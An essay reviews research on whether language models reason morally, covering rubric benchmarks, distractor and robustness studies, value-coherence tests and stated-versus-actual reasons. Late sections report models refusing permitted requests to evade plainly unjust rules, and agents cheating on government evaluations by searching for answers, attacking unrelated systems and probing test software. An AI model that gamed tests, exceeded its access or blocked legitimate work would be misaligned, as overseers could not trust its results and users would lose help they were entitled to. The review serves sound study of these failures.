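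Negative criteria make up less than a tenth of the real set, so a blank page would do much worse there. But this also means that the score mainly measures how many of the experts' points an answer covers, and a terrible recommendation lowers the score very little. The weights for the expedition add up to 51, so an answer that recommended leaving Alex behind but met every other criterion would score 48 ÷ 51, or 94%.

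Chiu and colleagues tested models from 2025, including the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, and focused on the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. On average, this reasoning satisfied 53% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, ranging from 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for the larger Qwen3 model. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company, as when GPT-5-mini satisfied 59% of these criteria and GPT-5 satisfied 56%.

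Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models spell out steps that large ones take without writing them down, so the judge, another language model, finds more to credit in the small models' answers. Some companies also release only a summary of a model's working. The judge gives no credit for a consideration that a model took into account but never wrote down, so an experienced officer who glanced at the charts and wrote only "Anna" would fail this test.

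Human experts didn't score highly either. To check the criteria, Chiu and colleagues asked six experts to write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the scenarios, and five others to argue well for the opposite conclusions. The two groups averaged 53% and 55%. So a model that scores 70% may not have missed anything a good philosopher would have mentioned, though the models' answers may have differed in length from the experts'.

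### Asking models to write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the original comparison was unfair because the experts wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays. Essay writers have to choose which points to include, so leaving one out doesn't show that they couldn't have thought of it. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task. For 100 of the scenarios, each model wrote a list of at least 20 criteria, and another model judged whether each expert's criterion made the same point as one on the model's list.

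| Model | Human criteria captured by its list (%) | Score of its open answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The top three were leading models when they were released. The other four are small, and the last has only three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). That model still captured 81% of the human criteria, just over two percentage points less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 8B captured more than Gemini. But in open answers, the best small model scored about ten points below the worst of the top three.

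Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of what matters morally in these scenarios. That may be true, but a three-billion-parameter model scores nearly as well as a leading one on their measure, so we can't learn much from it about how leading models differ from each other or from people. The measure probably shows that a model knows what *kinds* of thing tend to matter in a dilemma. An officer could know that frightened patients sometimes turn down treatment because of the cost, include this on every checklist she was asked to write, and still take Anna at her word when she says somebody else should have the bed.

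The measure also favors long lists, because it doesn't penalize irrelevant points. On a sample of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per scenario, while the experts wrote about 23. The measure may favor vague lists too, since a criterion such as "considers everyone affected" could be counted as matching several more specific ones.

When Zhu and Lazar compared human and model criteria by textual similarity, across 500 scenarios and 11 models, only 53.5% of the human criteria had a close match. That figure is probably too low, because two people can express the same concern in different words. The real overlap may lie between 53.5% and 81%. Scoring lists that models had written for a different scenario would be a useful check. If a list about the Himalayan expedition matched half the criteria for a dilemma about a school prom, much of the 81% would come from points that fit almost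 any dilemma.

The points each side missed are more informative than the totals. In one scenario, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's list left out that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist might write the feature anyway. The expert's list left out that the journalist is a lifelong fan and may be biased. All of these facts are relevant, and a reader who relied on either list alone would have missed some of them.

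Zhu and Lazar counted such differences in 100 scenarios chosen to favour the human side. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. But 2,559 of the models' extra points were mainly about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. On consequences, harms and benefits, where the task is closest to finding morally relevant facts, the models added 878 points and the humans 917.

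Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the human criteria. The experts were instructed that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule. One gave credit only to answers explaining that a patient who refuses medication leaves the therapist with "an unclear path forward". GPT-5.4 rewrote it to cover the practical implications of declining medication in general. After similar changes to all the flagged criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

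This convincingly undermines the claim that the models had reasoned badly, because an answer can be excellent without making one particular remark about a therapist. It is weaker evidence that they reason well. Under the rewritten criteria, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored 89.0%, so the criteria are now too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. The rewriting may also have removed details that a sensitive reader would notice and a careless one would miss.

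### Advice that people rate highly

Researchers can avoid setting criteria by asking people whose moral advice is better. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Snoswell and colleagues regard such comparisons as an advance on older tests in which judges only had to guess which answer came from a machine.

The finding is useful evidence about whether people will trust a model's advice, but weaker evidence about whether the model found the relevant facts. Lazar warns that raters are often swayed by irrelevant features of an answer, such as its length and style. The raters in his group's experiment didn't prefer professional philosophers' answers to those of the public. Perhaps the philosophers' answers were no better, which would fit the evidence that philosophers are as prone to order effects as anyone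 else. Or perhaps the raters couldn't recognise a better answer.

The raters also agreed with one another less than it might appear. On average, 72% of them sided with the majority in the first experiment and 73% in the second, but raters choosing at random would have averaged a little over 60%, because a majority is always at least half. Even perfect agreement could reflect only a shared preference for longer answers.

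Suppose one adviser writes a warm and thoughtful page about respecting Anna's wish to give up the bed, and another writes, "Ask her if she's worried about the bill." Raters who hadn't spotted the clerk's form might well prefer the page. They need to know the relevant facts to judge whether an adviser noticed them.

### Video, and noticing without being asked

A photograph or a video contains many details that nobody chose to mention, so it should be a better test of noticing relevant facts than a written case. EgoNormia, which MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues published in 2025, gives models scenes from first-person video and has them choose the most appropriate action and its justification from a set of options. According to Zhu and Lazar, the best image-capable models of the time performed far worse than humans.

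Some of this gap may come from the questions. Lazar's group inspected the data and found a lot of ambiguity about which answers were right. Multiple-choice options also point the model to some of the relevant facts. If a question about a video of the ward included the option "ask the patient whether she can afford to stay", a model could choose it without having detected the form in Anna's hand.

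Lazar and colleagues therefore built *NoRA* (2026), in which a model has to work out the facts from first-person video and connect them to reasons and possible next actions. They labelled 190 clips by hand. They have no human scores to compare with the models', and Lazar says they can't make definitive claims about how well models reason about what they see. He also reports promising early signs from training models on this kind of example.

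Even a video clip provides a clue, because somebody cut it around a moment that mattered. The instructions provide a bigger one, because most of these tests ask for a moral analysis, or for the best action in a situation that obviously calls for one. Nobody on the ward asks the officer what is morally relevant about Anna's remark. The officer may be checking a dose when she hears it, and has to realise by herself that it needs thought.

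Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing models on the unedited information that working AI agents receive and produce. Lazar suggests doing this with logs of real agents' work in which researchers know that something morally relevant happened. Human reviewers, with help from AI agents, would establish what it was, and a model would then have to find it in the log by itself. The researchers should also include many logs in which nothing morally relevant happened. Otherwise, a model that raised a moral concern about everything would get a perfect score.

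## Do language models' judgements and actions depend on the relevant facts?

A model can list Anna's danger among the relevant facts without basing its verdict on it. Its training data may have included hundreds of discussions in which the sicker patient got the hospital bed, and it may be repeating the usual answer. Under the sufficiency claim, an agent must detect the relevant facts, treat them as reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Researchers test the steps after detection by changing a case to see how this affects the verdict, and by comparing models' stated judgements with their actions.

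### The facsimile problem

The basic difficulty is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. According to the UAB Reporter, language models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard moral test questions, the answers and the commentary on them. A good answer to a famous dilemma is therefore little evidence of moral reasoning. Similarly, an officer who had memorised all her hospital's past decisions would do well in an exam made up of old cases.

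Haas and colleagues propose adversarial questions instead, which are new to the model and which it should get wrong if it guesses what the examiner wants to hear. Their example involves artificial insemination in a family where a father is also a half-brother. Moore and Gottlieb use a similar case in *Moral evaluations*, a set of teaching slides. A man doesn't know he is infertile, but others do. In one version, his father agrees to help by sleeping with the man's wife, and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone is fully informed and consents. A model that judges by resemblance to familiar cases might condemn both as incest, but a model that responds to reasons should find much less wrong with the donation.

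These two versions differ in several ways, so if a model condemns only the first, its judgement might depend on the sex or on the deceit. To find out which, an examiner would need mixed versions, such as a clinic donation that the family hides from the husband.

Failing a test like this is stronger evidence than passing it. If a model calls the open donation incest, its verdict depends on the wrong feature, at least in this case. If it gives a sensible answer, that may have been luck, or the case may have resembled something in its training data. Evidence of competence has to come from many variations, in which the verdict stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the day of the week, and shifts in the right direction when a relevant one changes, such as the secrecy. Both kinds of variation are needed, because a model that never changes its verdict would pass every test that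 varies only irrelevant details.

Haas and colleagues also want examiners to vary the wording and format of each question. They cite a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they chose from a list or answered briefly in their own words. Testing is also harder because cultures disagree about some moral questions, and so about how a verdict should change when the facts do. This matters less for tests that change only irrelevant details, since presumably no culture thinks the format of a question affects what is right.

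If a model passed every test of this kind, calling it a facsimile would no longer give us a reason to expect mistakes. Someone could still call it one, but their objection would have to be about something else, such as the model's lack of feeling.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold. An officer who changed her mind about Anna because somebody had relabelled the charts would not be weighing the relevant facts.

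Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested a subtler influence. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant. One story might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. They put each story in front of moral questions that had nothing to do with it. In one set of questions, the model had to choose between two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring him. The researchers measured how much of the model's probability went to the action that followed a common moral rule:

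Score = P(follows the rule) ÷ [P(follows the rule) + P(breaks the rule)]

They averaged the score over both orders of the options, which removes one of the biases in how a test presents its options.

In cases with a clearly better action, unpleasant stories lowered the score of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered its score too. In these cases, no model scored much more than 10 points lower after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from having a long, unrelated text in front of a short question, rather than from the text's mood.

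Qwen3 4B, another small model, is a better example of mood affecting judgement. When it had to say whether everyday actions were good, acceptable or wrong, unpleasant stories raised the probability of "wrong" by over 20 points compared with no story, and by over 15 points compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant shift on these questions or on longer dilemmas from an internet forum, but it became slightly less likely to follow the rules in the clear-cut choices between actions. Pictures had much weaker effects on the two models that saw them; the largest average shift was about 1.6 points.

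Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger for two of them. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. Qwen3's written reasoning suggests one cause. In a case about a roommate, it speculated that the user might be in a bad mood after the experience in the story, and considered what a person in that state was likely to do. A bad mood is relevant to predicting what someone will do, so the model may have been making that prediction instead of answering the question the researchers meant to ask.

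People are distractible too. Changing the order of two cases shifted professional ethicists' verdicts. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. But Shaw and colleagues did not give people the stories and questions they gave the models, so their study can't show whether models are easier to distract than people.

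The results bear on the second and third steps of the sufficiency claim. If a foul smell makes a model judge an action more harshly, either the model has counted the smell as a reason or the smell has distorted the weight it gives to other reasons. Lazar later found that distractions don't change which facts models list as relevant, but a model could list the same facts and still weigh them differently. However, the models that Shaw and colleagues tested are far weaker than today's best, and the strongest of them was also the steadiest.

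### Changes that should matter

An officer's inclination to give Anna the bed should grow, or at least not shrink, as the bed does more for her. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences follow this pattern. They took statements describing outcomes from an earlier study and used a model to write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking these "ladders", they kept 100. They had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, with the order of the two options reversed half the time. A ladder passes against an alternative if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

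Suppose that the ladder is how much the bed would improve Anna's chance of survival, and that the alternative is keeping the promise to Ben. Three invented agents might choose Anna this often:

| Gain in Anna's chance of survival (points) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent (%) | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 | Yes |
| Agent with one dip (%) | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 100 | No |
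| Agent who always picks Anna (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |

The third agent passes without responding to the size of the gain at all. This is sometimes reasonable, because even the smallest gain might outweigh a trivial alternative. But it means that the test detects reversals, and an agent can avoid reversals by not responding. Ajayi and colleagues also report how often the choices showed a statistically clear trend along the ladder, and the two measures often disagree:

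| Model | Ladders without a reversal (%) | Ladders with a clear trend (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5, without reasoning | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 25.3 | 86.1 |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1 | 87.4 |

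A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Going by the first column, this further training seems to make a model's values far more coherent. But the base model shows a clear trend most often, and Opus 4.6 least often. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus's average curves are unusually flat, so some of its high score may come from ladders on which it hardly responded.

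The comparison with the base model has another weakness. The researchers scored that model from its probabilities but scored the others from repeated choices, which were mostly the same each time. If the probabilities were used directly in the curves, a fall from 0.412 to 0.411 would count as a reversal, while a model that chose the same statement every time would produce ties, which don't count as reversals. The gap between 10% and 80% probably exaggerates the difference in coherence.

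Still, many of the reversals are real inconsistencies. When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one about 97% of the time. So a model can prefer a 50-point gain for Anna to a 40-point gain, but be less willing to break the promise for the larger gain. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason first made such reversals much rarer, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned first. Larger models weren't consistently better either, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4.

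Models with reasoning switched on also varied by subject, averaging 89% on ladders about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom. Lazar suspects that training as an assistant gives a model stable values only on subjects close to that training, and that on other subjects it falls back on the mixture of characters in the base model. He hasn't tested this yet. If he is right, an examiner who found that a model had stable values about hospital beds could not assume the same about religion.

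This study comes closest to testing the third step, weighing, but it concerns preferences between outcomes rather than moral verdicts. Lazar also warns against expecting models' real choices to match the preferences they state in forced choices.

### Are the stated reasons the operative ones?

Comparing the reasons a model gives before and after deciding is one way to check whether its explanations reflect how it decides. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, did this with 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose which of two people or groups to save. They used another model to sort the reasons into consequentialist ones, about outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and deontological ones, about duties and principles such as treating everyone equally.

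When models reasoned first, their reasons were almost balanced, at about 53% consequentialist to 47% deontological. When they decided first and explained afterwards, the split was about 62% to 38%. This change doesn't by itself show that the later explanations were false, because the models also made different decisions, which may call for different reasons. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

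Across models, the reasons given before deciding were generally a much better predictor of how often a model saved the larger group than the reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations given afterwards may serve to meet people's expectations instead of reporting how the model decided. They don't claim to have shown that the earlier reasons cause the decision, and a model could settle on the larger group at once and then write reasons that lead to that choice.

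An examiner could test whether a model's written reasoning produces its choice by editing that reasoning partway through. Suppose she deletes every mention of Anna's danger, inserts a sentence saying that Anna is stable, and lets the model continue. If it chooses Anna just as often and still cites her danger, the written reasoning probably didn't produce the choice.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, are more sceptical of models' stated reasons. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and sorted them by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Most human adults reason at stage four, which centres on law and social order. The models' answers were overwhelmingly at stages five and six, which appeal to rights and universal principles. The models also answered very different dilemmas in almost the same way. Kasat and colleagues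 call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it.

The missing development matters less than *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* suggests, because an agent can be competent whatever its history, like the officer with surgically implanted judgement. The similarity of the answers is also ambiguous, because a person with firm principles might give the same kind of reason in all six dilemmas. The paper itself presents the link between this language and alignment training, which is meant to give models good values, as an inference from correlation.

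Its more damaging finding is that some of the models systematically chose actions that didn't fit their own justifications. An officer who argues that a danger of death outranks any promise, and then gives Ben the bed, has not acted on the reasons she gave. These models likewise fail at the link between the third step and the fourth, however impressive their arguments. Kasat and colleagues found this in only some of the models, so it isn't inevitable in language models.

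### Rules that don't deserve obedience

Another way to test whether models respond to relevant facts is to vary whether a rule deserves to be followed. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote 1,290 requests for help in getting around a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, something defeated it:

- The body that imposed the rule had no authority to do so.
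- The rule was unjust, absurd or obsolete.
- Somebody was applying a sound rule unfairly, for example by enforcing it selectively.
- The user had a compelling reason to make an exception.

One request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The researchers excluded cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, so the injustice should have been obvious to anyone who believed the user.

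Language models' conduct depends on the relevant facts, but only weakly. Across 18 model versions from seven families, models helped with 24.6% of the requests to evade defeated rules and 4.2% of the requests to evade good ones. Some of the refusals had another justification, because 57% of the requests about defeated rules called for information that could be dangerous in itself. Models still refused about 60% of the other requests about defeated rules, although the gap between how often they helped evade defeated rules and good ones grew from 20 percentage points to 33.

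Models varied a great deal. No version of GPT-5.4 helped with more than 11% of the requests about defeated rules, and letting it reason made no real difference. Grok 4 helped with 58% of them, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade good rules. Pattison and colleagues describe it as more permissive rather than more discriminating. That is a little harsh, since its gap of 24.5 points is slightly above the average, but helping with a third of the requests to evade good rules is still a serious fault. Gemini and Claude distinguished best between the two kinds of rule, though no model helped often with requests about defeated rules and rarely with requests about good ones.

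Pattison and colleagues also found that the models discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of the cases about defeated rules, and in more than half of their refusals. The researchers conclude that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. Lazar attributes this to how companies train the models, not to a limit on their abilities. On this reading, the models manage the first three steps and fail the fourth, like the officer who concludes that Anna should have the bed and then gives in to Ben's family.

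The evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks. A response counted as discussing the problem even if the model concluded that the rule was sound and refused for that reason. The model that classified the responses also reported such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Some refusals may therefore come from weighing the reasons badly or not noticing them.

A model also has a reason for caution that a written case can't remove. It hears only the user's side, and thousands of users may send it similar stories, some of them false. If a stranger told the officer that a hospital rule was illegitimate and asked how to get around it, she could sensibly refuse until she had checked. But this would be a poor reason to treat a landlord's absurd rule like a rule about nuclear material. A competent agent would adjust its caution to how much harm would follow if the user were lying.

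### What models say and what they do

Most of these tests examine models' answers, but the fourth step of the sufficiency claim is about action. Shaw and colleagues mention several studies that found a "value-action gap" between models' stated values and the values their actions imply. The gap matters more as companies use models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

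In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that some of these agents cheated in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked unrelated systems, or probed the testing software for the answer. When a user challenged them, they called the rule-breaking "wrong" in fewer than half of cases. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers think the cheating results from how companies train and align the models.

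Only some of the answers suggest a gap between judgement and conduct. A model that cheats and then says cheating was wrong may have known what it should do and not done it, which is a failure at the fourth step. A model that cheats and defends itself may not count the rule as a reason at all, which is a failure at the second step. Its judgement and conduct would then agree, and both would be bad. Neither answer is strong evidence, because both come after the act and in response to a challenge. The first model may only be agreeing with the user, and the second may be making excuses.

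A better test would get the model's judgement separately from its action. The examiner could describe the task in a fresh conversation, ask whether an agent may look up the answers, and then give the same model the task without mentioning the question. She could also vary whether the rules allow looking things up. If the model says cheating is wrong but looks up the answers whether or not the rules allow it, it can recognise the relevant fact but doesn't act on it.
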